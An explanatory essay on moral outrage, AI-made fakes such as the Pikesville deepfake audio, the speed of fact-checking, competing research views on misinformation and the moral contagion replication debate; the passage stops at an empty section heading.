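# Outrage, synthetic media and the speed of verification

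## What outrage, synthetic media and verification are, and why speed matters

Moral outrage is anger mixed with disgust at a perceived moral wrong. On social media it appears as furious captions, angry replies and demands that someone be fired, and many researchers think posts that provoke it spread further than other posts. Generative AI has made it easy to fabricate pictures, sound and video that provoke outrage. Verification means establishing whether a post is genuine and telling users, which takes time. Researchers, platforms and fact-checkers disagree about whether an enraging fake usually reaches its audience before anyone can check it.

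### The Pikesville recording

On 17 January 2024 an Instagram account that covers crime in Baltimore posted a fake recording of Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in suburban Maryland, and presented it as real. A voice like Eiswert's complained of "ungrateful Black kids", disparaged Jewish families and talked of getting rid of staff members. Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, later took a plea deal over the recording. Eiswert had been investigating him over a $1,916 payment to Darien's roommate. The names on the recording included Darien's own nickname, "DJ".

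The clip began as an email attachment. Police wrote in charging documents, reported by The Baltimore Banner, that three teachers, including Darien, received it the night before it went viral. Another of them forwarded it to a student "who she knew would rapidly spread the message", the media and the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. Segelbaum and Griffin (2025), in *‘Life will never be the same’*, report prosecutors' account that the clip reached social media about 30 minutes after the email. Both versions can be true if a few people posted it that night and the large accounts found it the next day.

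Kushner (2024), in *Welcome to Fakesville*, reconstructs the hours that followed. The Instagram account had some 240,000 followers. The president of the local teachers' association heard the clip in her office that morning. At 5 p.m. DeRay McKesson, an activist and former pupil of Eiswert's, shared it with 900,000 followers on X and called for the principal to be fired immediately. Death threats followed, and at 8 p.m. a detective came to Eiswert's door with officers who stayed to guard the family. Within hours, one of the most shared versions was nearing two million views, according to the BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community*. That is about 60 times the population of Pikesville.

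Knowledge of what the recording was came much more slowly:

- 17 January 2024. Detectives interviewed Eiswert on the day the clip spread. He denied the remarks, said he believed someone had used AI, and named Darien as the likely culprit, Segelbaum and Griffin report. He had no proof.
- The same week. Billy Burke, who led the union representing Eiswert, told The Baltimore Banner "We believe that it is AI generated" and noted that the clip contained no other voice. The school system said it could not confirm the recording's veracity, though its superintendent called the statements deeply disturbing. Eiswert's lawyers later alleged that the union gave the system an expert analysis within 48 hours showing that the audio was not genuine, as The Baltimore Banner reported. The parties settled that lawsuit in 2025, so no court ruled on the allegation.
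- 30 January. The superintendent declined to comment on reports of AI and gave no date for the end of the investigation, according to Price (2024), in *Pikesville High principal still facing scrutiny by school system*.
- March. Siwei Lyu, who directs a media forensics laboratory at the University at Buffalo, ran the clip through five detection programs. Four rated it AI-generated with 99% certainty and one with 74%. Lyu told The Baltimore Banner that such tools are not as good as DNA or fingerprints.
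- 25 April. Police arrested Darien at an airport, and their chief announced "conclusive evidence that the recording was not authentic", as Michigan Public (2024) reported. This was 99 days after the Instagram post.
- 28 April 2025. Darien entered an Alford plea, which concedes that prosecutors could prove their case without admitting guilt, and received four months in jail. Detectives had needed nine months to unlock his phone. They then discovered that he had searched for "AI Voice Cloning" and had uploaded a private conversation with Eiswert from 2023 to a cloning website.

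The phone mattered because the acoustic evidence was weaker than the police announcement suggested. Berman's *A Deep Dive Into the Pikesville, MD, Racist/Antisemitic Deepfake Audio* describes a January 2025 hearing at which the prosecution's expert, Catalin Grigoras, would not say that AI had made the clip. Grigoras testified that the voice ran for 44 seconds without a breath and that the file had six major discontinuities, so it could not be an original recording. But someone had added background noise that could hide the traces of a synthetic voice, and Grigoras could not rule out hand editing. In the April 2024 charging documents, police had said that Grigoras found traces of AI-generated content.

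The date of verification depends on what one counts. Eiswert denied the recording within a day, but independent detection results reached the public only in March, and an official statement only in late April. The early denial did little good. The BBC found that when the Banner's reporter published the union's explanation, many readers took it for an excuse, and it added to the backlash. They had some grounds for suspicion, since Richard Forno, a cybersecurity academic, told The Baltimore Banner that chief executives and public officials had blamed AI for remarks that others said they had made. According to TAG24's *Fake Maryland school principal racist audio stokes AI alarm*, McKesson conceded that he had been wrong once the charges came out, but Kushner found McKesson's post still online that August. A Baltimore man who had reshared the clip told the BBC months afterwards that many people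 in the city still did not know it was false.

A fake from late 2026 was much easier to catch than the Pikesville clip. The video showed people hanging England flags from their balconies, supposedly after a housing agency had told a pensioner to take his down. In *Video of England flags hanging from flats* (2026), published on 30 November, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact judged it AI-generated because the St George's Cross was wrong in places and the sound had glitches. A viewer who knew the flag could have noticed the error without laboratory analysis or a warrant. The Pikesville clip had no picture to check, and its script used staff names and school jargon that an outsider would not know.

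A fake can spread despite visible errors. People shared a clip of a flag-waving march thousands of times online even though it had glitches typical of AI, according to Full Fact's *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* (2026). In September 2026, many people who reacted to a picture of teachers threatening to resign over a pride flag seemed to think it was real, despite its AI watermark, according to Full Fact's *Image of teachers saying they would quit over pride flag removal* (2026).

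### What counts as outrage

Outrage is a moral form of anger. A delayed train makes people angry, but they feel outrage only if they think somebody has done wrong. The perceived wrong differs from case to case. In Pikesville it was a racist official in charge of children. In the flags video it was a housing agency punishing an old man for patriotism. In a clip that Full Fact's *Fake video of woman complaining about church bells was made with AI* (2026) debunked, it was a woman arguing that churches should stop ringing their bells on Sunday mornings because the sound disturbs Muslims.

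Researchers cannot observe outrage directly, so they infer it from four common measures, which capture somewhat different things. The simplest is the share of a post's Facebook reactions that are the angry face. These reactions come from large numbers of real readers, but they don't show whether a reader felt moral anger or irritation, or was angry at the event or at the person who posted it. With word lists, a program counts terms that a dictionary marks as moral and emotional, such as "shameful", so it misses sarcasm and any phrase not on the list. A trained classifier is a model that learns from thousands of posts that people have labelled as outraged or not. It can recognise wording that no list contains, but it tends to do worse on topics and platforms unlike the ones it learned from. The most direct measure is to ask study participants to rate how outraged an item makes them. Ratings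 cost more to collect, cover fewer posts, and come from people who know they are being studied.

Word lists and text classifiers can also miss outrage provoked by fabricated pictures and sound, because they score only the caption or the replies. A video that enrages its viewers can have a neutral caption. A low outrage score for a set of AI-made posts could therefore mean that the posts are mild, or that the footage is enraging but the scored text is not.

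### Synthetic and miscaptioned media

Synthetic media are images, audio or video generated or substantially altered with AI. "Deepfake" is the popular word for those that imitate a real person. Synthetic media have become much cheaper to make. Hany Farid, a forensics specialist at Berkeley, told Fortune (2024) that anyone could clone a voice from 30 seconds of speech, for free or for a few dollars a month.

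Miscaptioned media are real footage or photographs with a false time, place or story attached, and they can serve the same grievances. Full Fact's *Video of boys being arrested is from 2008 TV programme* examined a clip that users had passed off as an arrest over England flags, when one of the boys had stolen a package of women's boots. Full Fact's *Viral photo of street with England flags is not recent* traced a picture of a decorated street to a 2023 Nike advertisement. Miscaptioning continues alongside the AI fakes: three days after the balcony video, Full Fact's *Viral video shows man catching pigeons in Mexico, not UK* (2026) reported that the footage came from Guanajuato.

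Checkers need different methods for miscaptioned footage and synthetic media. Software that looks for signs of AI will correctly classify the 2008 arrest footage as authentic, but that doesn't help a reader misled by the caption. The checker has to find the original and compare its story with the caption's. Synthetic media may have no original, so the checker has to rely on errors in the file, watermarks, or evidence about who made it. Anyone who blames AI for the spread of false and enraging pictures also has to show that AI-made fakes do something that old footage with a new caption could not.

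### Cascades and the cost of delay

A cascade is the tree of reposts that grows from one original post. Suppose Ana posts a clip. Three friends repost it from her, four people repost it from those friends, and one person reposts it from one of those four. The cascade has nine posts, including Ana's. Its depth, the length of the longest chain of reposts, is three, and its breadth, the number of posts on the widest level, is four.

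Suppose an account with a million followers posts the same clip, and 200 followers repost it directly but nobody reposts from them. That cascade is far larger, with a breadth of 200 and a depth of one. Pikesville involved both patterns, since the clip went from a teacher to a student and outwards through the school, and also reached hundreds of thousands of people at once through McKesson and the Instagram account. A deep cascade needs many people to pass the clip on in turn, so a check can reach some of them before they do. A broad, shallow cascade may be nearly over by the time anyone has a reason to check the clip.

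Three kinds of verification have to keep pace with this growth. Professional fact-checkers, such as Full Fact's journalists, trace a post to its source and publish a verdict. Crowd notes are corrections written by a platform's users or by AI. The best known are X's Community Notes, which appear only after raters who usually disagree find them helpful. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) found that posts of a fabricated video of Mark Carney frequently carried these notes. Two of those posts drew about 2.4 million and 1.5 million views. Automated detection software estimates how likely it is that AI made a file, as Lyu's five programs did.

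Speed matters because a check can reduce only the shares that come after it. Let *S* be the fraction of a post's eventual shares that have already happened when the check appears, and let *r* be the fraction by which the check reduces the shares still to come. The check then prevents *r*(1 − *S*) of the total. If it halves later sharing but appears when 80% of the sharing is over, it prevents 10%. Had it appeared at 20%, it would have prevented 40%. Even a check that stopped all further sharing would prevent only 20% in the late case. The effect depends on how much of the sharing is over, not on how many hours have passed, so a verdict after one day may be early for a slow rumour and too late to help with a clip that a celebrity has posted. The formula leaves out harm that does not depend on the total number of shares, such as the threats that reached Eiswert's family on the first evening.

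### Three claims in one

The usual worry about outrage and AI fakes is that anger spreads a fake to its audience before anyone can show it is false. This worry combines three claims, and one can be true while another is false. The Pikesville clip fits all three, but people know about it because it spread, and we can't tell from one famous case how many enraging fakes failed to spread.

To test the claim that outrage increases sharing, researchers have to show that a post gets more shares because it provokes outrage, not because such posts also tend to concern big news or come from popular accounts.

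Another claim is that fabricated media benefits from outrage. This could be false even if outrage strongly drives sharing. AI-made posts might mostly be jokes, might spread through novelty or admiration, or might do no better than miscaptioned footage on the same theme.

The remaining claim, that checks arrive too late to matter, depends on both quantities in the formula above. A late check can still be worthwhile if much of the sharing is yet to come and users respond to it, while even an early check can fail if users don't respond. In Pikesville, the public had the correct explanation within days, but many people refused to believe it.

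## The main views on outrage and AI-made fakes

Researchers who study enraging fakes hold four main views, and one researcher can hold several. The outrage view is that outrage spreads fakes faster than people can check them. The sceptical view is that the alarm is overstated. The information view is that better information can reach people in time. The design view is that the conditions under which people share things have to change. Much of the evidence for all four comes from news links and web traffic between 2016 and 2021, before AI-generated pictures and voices became cheap to make.

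### The outrage view

People who share an enraging post often do it to show which side they are on, according to William Brady of Northwestern University and Killian McLoughlin and M.J. Crockett of Princeton. Brady explains in Northwestern University's *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online, new Northwestern study suggests* that someone who reposts a story about a scandal in the other party displays loyalty to their own, which can raise their standing in the group. The story works as a signal whether or not it is true. McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues write in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024) that outrage "need not be accurate to achieve its communicative goals".

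A person caught sharing a falsehood might lose face. Kellogg Insight's *Feeling Outraged?* (2024) reports that researchers think outrage lowers this risk, because the sharer can claim they were only pointing out that the story was "outrageous if true". Platforms also reward outraged posts with likes and shares, so people learn to post more of them, and some come to share by habit without opening the article.

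Brady and colleagues conclude that fact-checks, which tell people what is true, and accuracy prompts, which remind them to care about it, have little effect on people whose aim is to show loyalty. Brady thinks people can usually tell a false headline from a true one but don't use that ability when the headline enrages them. He therefore wants moderators to consider how much outrage a post could provoke, as well as whether it is false. *Moral leniency towards belief-consistent disinformation may help explain its spread* (2023) reports experiments consistent with his view, in which participants found misleading posts more acceptable when the posts matched their beliefs, even when they knew the posts were misleading.

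The argument is weakest on whether corrections can work. A post can signal loyalty through outrage without being accurate, but its sender may still mind being shown wrong in public. A correction displayed under the post could therefore work even on people who care little about accuracy. Brady left this possibility open, telling PsyPost's *Misinformation thrives on outrage, study finds* that measures focused on facts might not be effective against the most outrageous items, and that the question needs more research. Iyer (2024), in *Researchers Consider the Relationship Between Misinformation, Outrage, and the Sharing of Content*, put it more strongly, writing that such measures are "bound to fail" if outrage drives the spread. The team's platform data, from 2017 and 2020–21, also consist of posts that link to news articles, so they can't show whether outrage helps cloned voices spread in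 the same way.

McLoughlin illustrates the tactic with an advertisement from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran influence campaigns around American elections. The advertisement, aimed at Republicans, called immigrants parasites and asked whether it was time to get rid of them. Sceptics cite the same agency to argue the opposite.

### The sceptical view

Posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election. Newspapers repeated that number widely, but far fewer reported that the posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan, David Rothschild, Emily Thorson and Duncan Watts give both figures in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) and argue that public debate regularly leaves out the denominator. They reviewed studies of what people,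 mostly Americans, saw online between 2016 and 2021, and found that average exposure to untrustworthy and extremist sources was low and that small groups accounted for most of it.

| What researchers counted | When (United States) | How common it was | Who accounted for most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to 490 untrustworthy websites | Around the 2016 election | 5.9% of visits to news sites | The 20% of people with the most conservative information diets made 62% of the visits |
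| Links to untrustworthy sites on Twitter | 2016 campaign | 6.7% of the political links people saw | 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures |
| Posts by Russian influence accounts on Twitter | 2016 campaign | A tiny part of people's information diets | 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures, and 10% for 98% |
| Vaccine-sceptical content | 2016–2019 | No average given | Less than 1% of people consumed 85% of it |
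| Videos from extremist YouTube channels | July to December 2020 | Fewer than 10% of viewers saw any in the autumn | 6.3% of users accounted for 79.8% of exposure |

Most heavy consumers had sought out the material. People who watched extremist channels on YouTube were more likely to have expressed hostile sexism and racial resentment beforehand, and only 0.4% of the site's recommendations led to such channels. In Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024), Rothschild said it is very rare for people to come to YouTube for baking videos and end up on Nazi websites.

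Budak and colleagues also warn against judging what people see by what they share. In one American study, 7.0% of clicks on links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times went to fake news sites, compared with 2.5% of clicks in representative data. Anyone who studies only viral posts will therefore overestimate how much false news people read.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier apply the same reasoning to generative AI. The core of the argument in Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, is this:

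1. A larger supply of false stories changes what people consume only if such stories are scarce, or if people want more of them than they can find.
2. They are not scarce. They cost little to make, they are rarely behind paywalls, and most go unnoticed.
3. People who want them can easily find them, because almost any story will do if it supports the right narrative.
4. So cheaper production will have little effect on how far misinformation spreads.

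People's limited attention also restricts how many fakes they see. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* argues that generative AI makes a fake cheaper to create but no cheaper to distribute. According to sceptics, better quality won't change much either, since propagandists have had Photoshop for decades and still often use old photographs with new captions, which are good enough for the purpose. Simon, Altay and Mercier estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to tip the balance in favour of misinformation.

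These authors have mostly held their position since. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie, had overshadowed AI in the elections of 2023 and 2024. They cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, in which people were good at spotting false news but too suspicious of true news. They concede that propagandists may abandon cruder methods now that a convincing deepfake takes minutes rather than days to make, and they call the effect on persuasion an open question. Altay's article *Rethinking the problem of misinformation and its solutions* (2026) restates the wider case. The preprint, *How Effective Are Interventions Against Misinformation?*, recommends reducing demand for misinformation, building trust in reliable sources and strengthening democratic institutions.

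The sceptics and Brady agree that people often share dubious news for reasons other than accuracy. Simon and Altay write that people share it when it would be "interesting-if-true", which is close to Brady's "outrageous if true". The two camps disagree about how many people see what is shared and whether it changes anything.

The weakest premise, when applied to AI-made fakes, is that almost any false story will do. That is true for someone who wants another reason to distrust immigrants or vaccines, but not for someone who wants evidence against a particular person. No old clip contained Eric Eiswert, the Pikesville principal, making racist remarks, so whoever wanted such a recording had to fake one.

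The exposure figures also leave out much of the relevant material. Most of the studies rated whole websites as trustworthy or not and, as Budak and colleagues acknowledge, lacked data on what people saw inside platforms, especially on phone apps. Such counts don't include, for example, a fabricated video uploaded straight to Instagram.

National averages do not measure harm to one person. The 20 most viewed Facebook posts in the United States in early 2023 had 776.3 million views in total, or 0.04% of all views there that quarter. The Pikesville clip's two million views would be a negligible share of such a total, yet police still had to guard the principal's house. Budak and colleagues limit their claim to effects on mass opinion and ask platforms to measure exposure among the heaviest consumers, where they think real-world harm is most likely.

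### The reply to the sceptics

In *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (2024), Ecker, Tay and colleagues argue against the sceptics that misinformation is not negligible under a reasonably inclusive definition, and that it affects important beliefs and behaviours.

Much of the dispute over how common misinformation is comes from differing definitions. Counting every article from a list of untrustworthy websites can overstate the amount of false content, because some of those articles are accurate. It also misses a misleading story in a respectable newspaper, a politician's false claim on television, or a real photograph that an ordinary user posts with the wrong date. Budak and colleagues concede that errors run in both directions. On a narrow definition, they are probably right that the typical American saw little misinformation. A wider definition gives a higher estimate, but it also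 includes more material that is mild or ambiguous, whose effects may be smaller.

Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, accept that false stories shape the particular mistakes people make, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism, but deny that this makes the stories a cause of vaccine refusal. On their account, mistrust and polarisation lead people both to believe the story and to refuse the vaccine, so most of the refusal would remain without the story. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, reply that influence runs both ways and that a full account has to include indirect effects. *Thinking clearly about misinformation* (2024) had already described a loop in which distrust of institutions makes people more susceptible to false stories, which then deepen the distrust.

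Recent reviews partly support each side. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, an October 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes misinformation's effects on beliefs as typically very large and its effects on attitudes as modest. However, changed beliefs don't reliably change behaviour. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.17 between the two, so belief accounts for about 3% of the variation in what people do. The results vary a good deal, but the averages make it risky to infer that a widely believed fake changed many votes or vaccination decisions.

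An enraging fake can do harm more directly, because people may share it, demand a dismissal or send a threat within minutes. *Thinking clearly about misinformation* proposes comparing the world as it is with one that is the same except for the suspected cause, a test that suits this case. Distrust of school officials may explain why many people in Baltimore believed the clip and rejected the explanation. But without the clip, it is hard to see why anyone would have threatened this principal that evening.

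Some of the sceptics' critics have also moved away from persuasion as the main worry. Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation as strategy*, argue that misinformation also serves to erode shared standards of truth and leave people uncertain and distrustful. If they are right, surveys of whether people believed a given fake will miss part of the damage. The claim is harder to test, because many other things also lower trust.

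### The information view

Many people who share a fake may simply believe it. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* (2025) found that people shared more partisan news with audiences who agreed with them, as one would expect on the outrage view. But the researchers couldn't tell whether participants who shared false news believed it, had not thought about it or did not care, and they treat belief as the default explanation. If that is correct, the sharers didn't know the news was false, and somebody could have told them.

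Supporters of the information view add that corrections work on people who see them. Even Simon and Altay accept that fact-checking reliably reduces false beliefs, though they find it has a negligible effect on feelings towards candidates and voting intentions. Reducing false beliefs may be enough for a fabricated recording, where readers mainly need to know whether the person said the words.

One view is that corrections fail mostly because they come late or appear where few sharers look, so they should arrive sooner and closer to the post. Ecker, Prike and Tay, in *Psychological interventions to combat misinformation*, recommend targeted corrections where a harmful claim arises and begins to spread. Community Notes on X puts the correction under the post itself and requires opposed raters to agree, which makes it harder for either side to dismiss a note as partisan. X has also opened the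 system to AI note writers, which can draft notes faster than people can. Backers of content credentials, signed records of a file's origin that travel with it, want to remove the delay altogether by having generators mark pictures as AI-made when they create them, so that the information exists before the first share.

The evidence for corrections is stronger than the evidence for general warnings. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* (2025) describes two experiments with 1,223 participants in total. A misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. Warning them beforehand about AI as a source lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly weaken the article's influence. Debunking the article afterwards did weaken its influence, but only the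 warning and the debunking together removed it. This is a problem for supporters of content credentials, because a notice that AI made something is more like the warning than the debunking. The experiments used text and measured reasoning, so they do not show how people would treat a labelled video they were about to share.

A correction also has to come from someone the audience trusts. Many readers rejected the correct explanation in Pikesville, and their suspicion had a basis, because dishonest people can use the existence of fakes to cast doubt on real evidence. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend. Adam Rose of the Starling Lab, a data-integrity project at Stanford and the University of Southern California, warned about it in The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). Credentials could help the owner of a genuine recording prove where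 it came from, but they would have done little for Eiswert. Most genuine recordings carry no credentials, so the lack of them in an emailed audio file doesn't prove that it is fake.

Corrections may not undo every effect of a fake. Simon and Altay describe a small German experiment in which people who had seen a deepfake found media of all kinds less credible, even after the researchers told them it was fake. The participants saw only one short clip and the researchers did not follow up, so the experiment can't show whether the suspicion lasted.

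### The design view

Somebody has to decide what is true before anyone can issue a correction, which takes time and invites dispute. Researchers who study friction and feed ranking look instead at platform features that affect every post, true or false.

A share button lets an angry user pass on a clip in a second. Engagement-based ranking then shows the clip to more people because others reacted to it, and angry replies count as reactions. Ranking may even promote an article that readers are condemning as misinformation, according to the researchers quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024). Brady makes the same point and blames both algorithms and human psychology, so the outrage view and the design view overlap.

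A platform could therefore limit the spread of an enraging fake before anyone knows it is fake, by adding a step before sharing or by giving angry reactions less weight in the ranking. The added step could also make fact-checks more useful, because corrections would appear earlier in a clip's spread.

Ceylan and Wood (2026) observe in *From likes to trusts* that most proposed remedies try to change users, for example by reminding them to think about accuracy or warning them about flawed arguments. They favour changing the feedback users give one another, so that a post can earn marks of trust as well as likes. Their proposal accepts the outrage researchers' account of habit and reward and tries to change what users are rewarded for.

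Design measures can also affect material that fact-checkers would not rate false. *We Failed The Misinformation Fight. Now What?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, criticises the habit of classifying everything as true or false, which focuses attention mainly on the danger that people will believe something untrue. Simon and Altay mention far-right politicians who use true stories about crimes by individual immigrants to support unfounded claims about migrant crime. Fact-checking the original story would not address that use of it, but friction would apply to the story as it does to a deepfake or a miscaptioned photograph.

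Budak and colleagues doubt that algorithms matter as much as the design view implies. When the far-right site Parler went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, its users moved to similar sites, so total consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall. In a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, the ranked feed showed people less material from untrustworthy sources than a chronological one did. Yet they also want platforms to answer for the subscriptions, payments and group features that let extremists build an audience, and those are design choices too.

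A platform that slows all enraging posts also slows the true ones. A genuine recording of a head teacher making racist remarks would provoke the same outrage as the Pikesville fake, and the public would have good reason to hear it. Supporters of the design view have to show that the delay is short enough, or the gain in accuracy large enough, to justify delaying true posts.

### Where the views part

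The disagreement comes down to eight questions that researchers can at least partly test.

1. Does outrage itself make posts spread? The outrage view depends on it. The sceptics could accept such an effect and still think that the audience is small.
2. Do angry people share without checking because accuracy does not matter to them, or because they believe the post? The more of them believe it, the more a correction can achieve.
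3. Does AI-made media spread through outrage? Brady and colleagues could be right about false news in general while AI-made posts travel for other reasons.
4. How much of the sharing is over when a check appears? If most of it is, the information view needs much faster checks, and slowing the post itself looks more attractive.
5. Can AI make verification fast enough without making it less accurate or less trusted? The information view now leans heavily on a positive answer.
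6. Do people act differently when they learn that a piece of media is AI-made? Those who share to show loyalty may pass it on anyway, and a label on a harmless picture may do nothing useful.
7. Does friction reduce the sharing of false posts more than that of true ones, and does the effect last once people get used to the extra step?
8. Does a different feed ranking reduce the outrage and misinformation that people see, and do they then think or behave differently? If demand matters most, as the sceptics argue, many users will find the same material elsewhere.

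## Whether outrage makes posts spread

People repost messages with moral and emotional wording somewhat more often than other messages. Researchers have found this in millions of posts, most of them about American politics, and experiments suggest that the wording is partly responsible for the extra reposts. But the effect is smaller and less consistent than the first study suggested, and many of the words researchers counted do not express outrage. Most of the posts date from 2015 to 2020, so few can have contained AI-made media.

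### How researchers measure moral contagion

The standard method comes from Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, who gave moral contagion its name. They worked in three steps:

1. They combined two existing dictionaries, one of moral words and one of emotional words. Of these words, 329 appeared only in the moral dictionary (such as "duty") and 819 only in the emotional one (such as "fear"). The 159 that appeared in both, such as "hate", are the moral-emotional words.
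2. They counted how many words of each type every tweet contained.
3. They ran a regression, a statistical model that estimates how the number of reposts changes with each count when other things stay the same. The other things were the author's number of followers, whether Twitter had verified the account, and whether the tweet had a link, picture or video.

Most tweets get no reposts and a few get thousands. The researchers therefore used a negative binomial regression, which suits such uneven counts. In simplified form it is:

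ln(expected reposts) = *a* + *b* × (number of moral-emotional words) + terms for the other words and the controls

Researchers report the incidence rate ratio, which is *e* to the power *b*. A ratio of 1 means that moral-emotional words make no difference, and a ratio of 1.20 means that each extra one goes with 20% more reposts.

Suppose a post with no moral-emotional words would get 100 reposts, and its author adds three such words. If each word multiplies the expected number of reposts by 1.20, that number becomes 100 × 1.20 × 1.20 × 1.20, or about 173. If each word multiplies it by 1.13, the average across the studies so far, it becomes about 144. Both estimates assume that the third word raises reposts by the same percentage as the first.

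The percentage increase is relative to the audience a post would have had anyway. In the 2017 data, only 23% to 30% of the tweets on each topic got any reposts. At the 1.13 rate, adding three moral-emotional words to a post with 0.5 expected reposts would raise that number to about 0.7. Wording alone will rarely make an obscure post go viral, but it can matter a good deal for an account with 240,000 followers, like the one that posted the Pikesville clip.

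### The first results

Brady and colleagues analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, including some about events in late 2015. Each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with 20% more retweets on average. The increase was 19% for gun control, 17% for same-sex marriage and 24% for climate change.

Words that were moral but not emotional made almost no difference to reposts, with ratios between 0.98 and 1.04. Words that were emotional but not moral had no effect on gun control tweets, but went with 15% more reposts on same-sex marriage and 8% more on climate change. Only words that were both moral and emotional went with more reposts on all three topics.

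The researchers also estimated each user's politics from follower networks and compared reposts by the author's own side with reposts by the other side. The effect of a moral-emotional word was 20% larger on the author's own side for gun control and 34% larger for climate change. The gun control difference was barely statistically significant, and there was no clear difference for same-sex marriage. If the pattern is real, a post with moral-emotional words gains most of its extra reposts from people already inclined to agree with it.

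### The letters X, Y and Z

A correlation in hundreds of thousands of tweets can be statistically significant and still mean very little. In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) set out to show how easily this happens. They reproduced the 2017 ratios from the original data, then applied the same model to six other collections totalling 380,471 tweets. This tested out-of-sample prediction. If moral-emotional words make people repost, the effect should also appear in tweets outside the original data.

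For comparison, they ran the same regression with a deliberately absurd predictor, the number of Xs, Ys and Zs in a tweet.

| Collection | Tweets | Ratio per moral-emotional word | Ratio per X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | 0.91 | 1.13 |
| Mueller report | 39,068 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | 1.02 (no clear effect) | 1.01 |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | 0.89 (no clear effect) | 1.00 (no clear effect) |
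| Women's March | 3,778 | 1.01 (no clear effect) | 0.89 |

Moral-emotional words were associated with more reposts in two of the six collections and with fewer in one. The letters were associated with more reposts in four. Burton and colleagues could add the original controls, such as follower numbers, only for the COVID-19 and Mueller tweets. With those controls, the Mueller effect remained but the COVID-19 effect shrank to 1.01.

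They also compared how well the models fitted the data, using a score that penalises extra variables. The count of X's, Y's and Z's beat the full moral contagion model in two collections and the count of moral-emotional words alone in five. The letters themselves presumably don't make people repost. Longer tweets contain more of every letter, which may partly explain the result.

The original result might also depend on choices that another careful researcher would have made differently, such as whether to control for hashtags or tweet length, and whether to leave out the ten most reposted tweets, the top thousand or none. A specification curve shows the results of all the defensible combinations side by side. Burton and colleagues drew such curves for their three largest collections, with between 28 and 40 versions of each analysis. The median ratio for moral-emotional words was about 1.20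 for COVID-19, 1.11 for the Mueller report and 0.98 for #MeToo. Depending on the collection and the choices, a researcher could have reported a positive effect, a negative one or none. The ratios for the letters varied less between versions, with medians between about 1.04 and 1.07 in all three collections.

The test shows that a significant ratio in such data is weak evidence by itself, not that moral-emotional words have no effect. Burton and colleagues write that moral contagion may well exist. Some of their collections were also poorly suited to detecting it. The election tweets all had more than 1,000 reposts, so there were no unsuccessful tweets to compare them with. The Women's March collection was so small that its margin of error ran from 0.77 to 1.38, which includes the original study's 1.20. The contrary result for #MeToo is harder to dismiss because it came from about 151,000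 tweets.

### What the replication settled

The original team responded with a much larger test. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) repeated the 2017 analysis on 849,266 posts and found a ratio of 1.15. They registered their plan beforehand so that they could not choose the analysis after seeing the results. *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter* (Hendrix, 2021) lists the topics in an early version: Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court, the border wall, the ban on transgender soldiers, the killing of George Floyd, and face masks, so the posts come from about 2018 to 2020.

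The team also did a meta-analysis of all the available studies, 27 from five laboratories, with 4.8 million observations. In the published version, Brady and colleagues put the average ratio at 1.13, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.06 to 1.20. The original estimate of 1.20 is at the top of that interval. Across that interval, three moral-emotional words would raise the 100 reposts in the example above to between 119 and 173.

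On average, the effect of moral-emotional wording persists in new data, although it is smaller than the first study suggested. The interval describes the average across studies, so the effect for a single topic can fall well outside it, as it did for #MeToo. Nobody can yet predict how much moral-emotional wording will help a post on a new topic spread.

The replication only partly resolves the objection about analytic choices. Registering a plan prevents researchers from picking the most favorable result, but Burton and colleagues had already pointed out that it does not show what other reasonable plans would have found. They wanted researchers to publish the full range of results.

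Brady and colleagues also doubted the word lists. In one of their own tests, the lists predicted human judgements of moral language fairly well for #MeToo tweets but hardly better than chance for hate speech. They therefore had GPT-3.5, a language model, rate the posts, and found moral contagion again. Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, used a later model on the nine collections from the 2017 and 2021 papers. They found a significant effect in seven, including #MeToo, where the ratio rose from 0.91 to 1.92.

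The model's ratios are often two or three times larger than those from the dictionaries, but the comparison is misleading because the model was used to detect moral content in general, not moral-emotional words. For the three 2017 topics, the dictionary ratios in the comparison match the original study's ratios for words that were moral but not emotional. The model was also only slightly more accurate than the dictionaries at identifying moral tweets (72% against 68% to 70%). The project is still in progress, and its results are better evidence that an effect exists than of how large it is.

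Pooling more studies cannot answer the most important objection, which is that all these ratios are correlations. Averaging the 27 studies will not remove a bias they all share. For example, people use the moral-emotional word "kill" after a mass shooting, when they also repost more because the news is important. In a regression, reposts caused by the event will look like an effect of the word.

### Whether the wording causes the sharing

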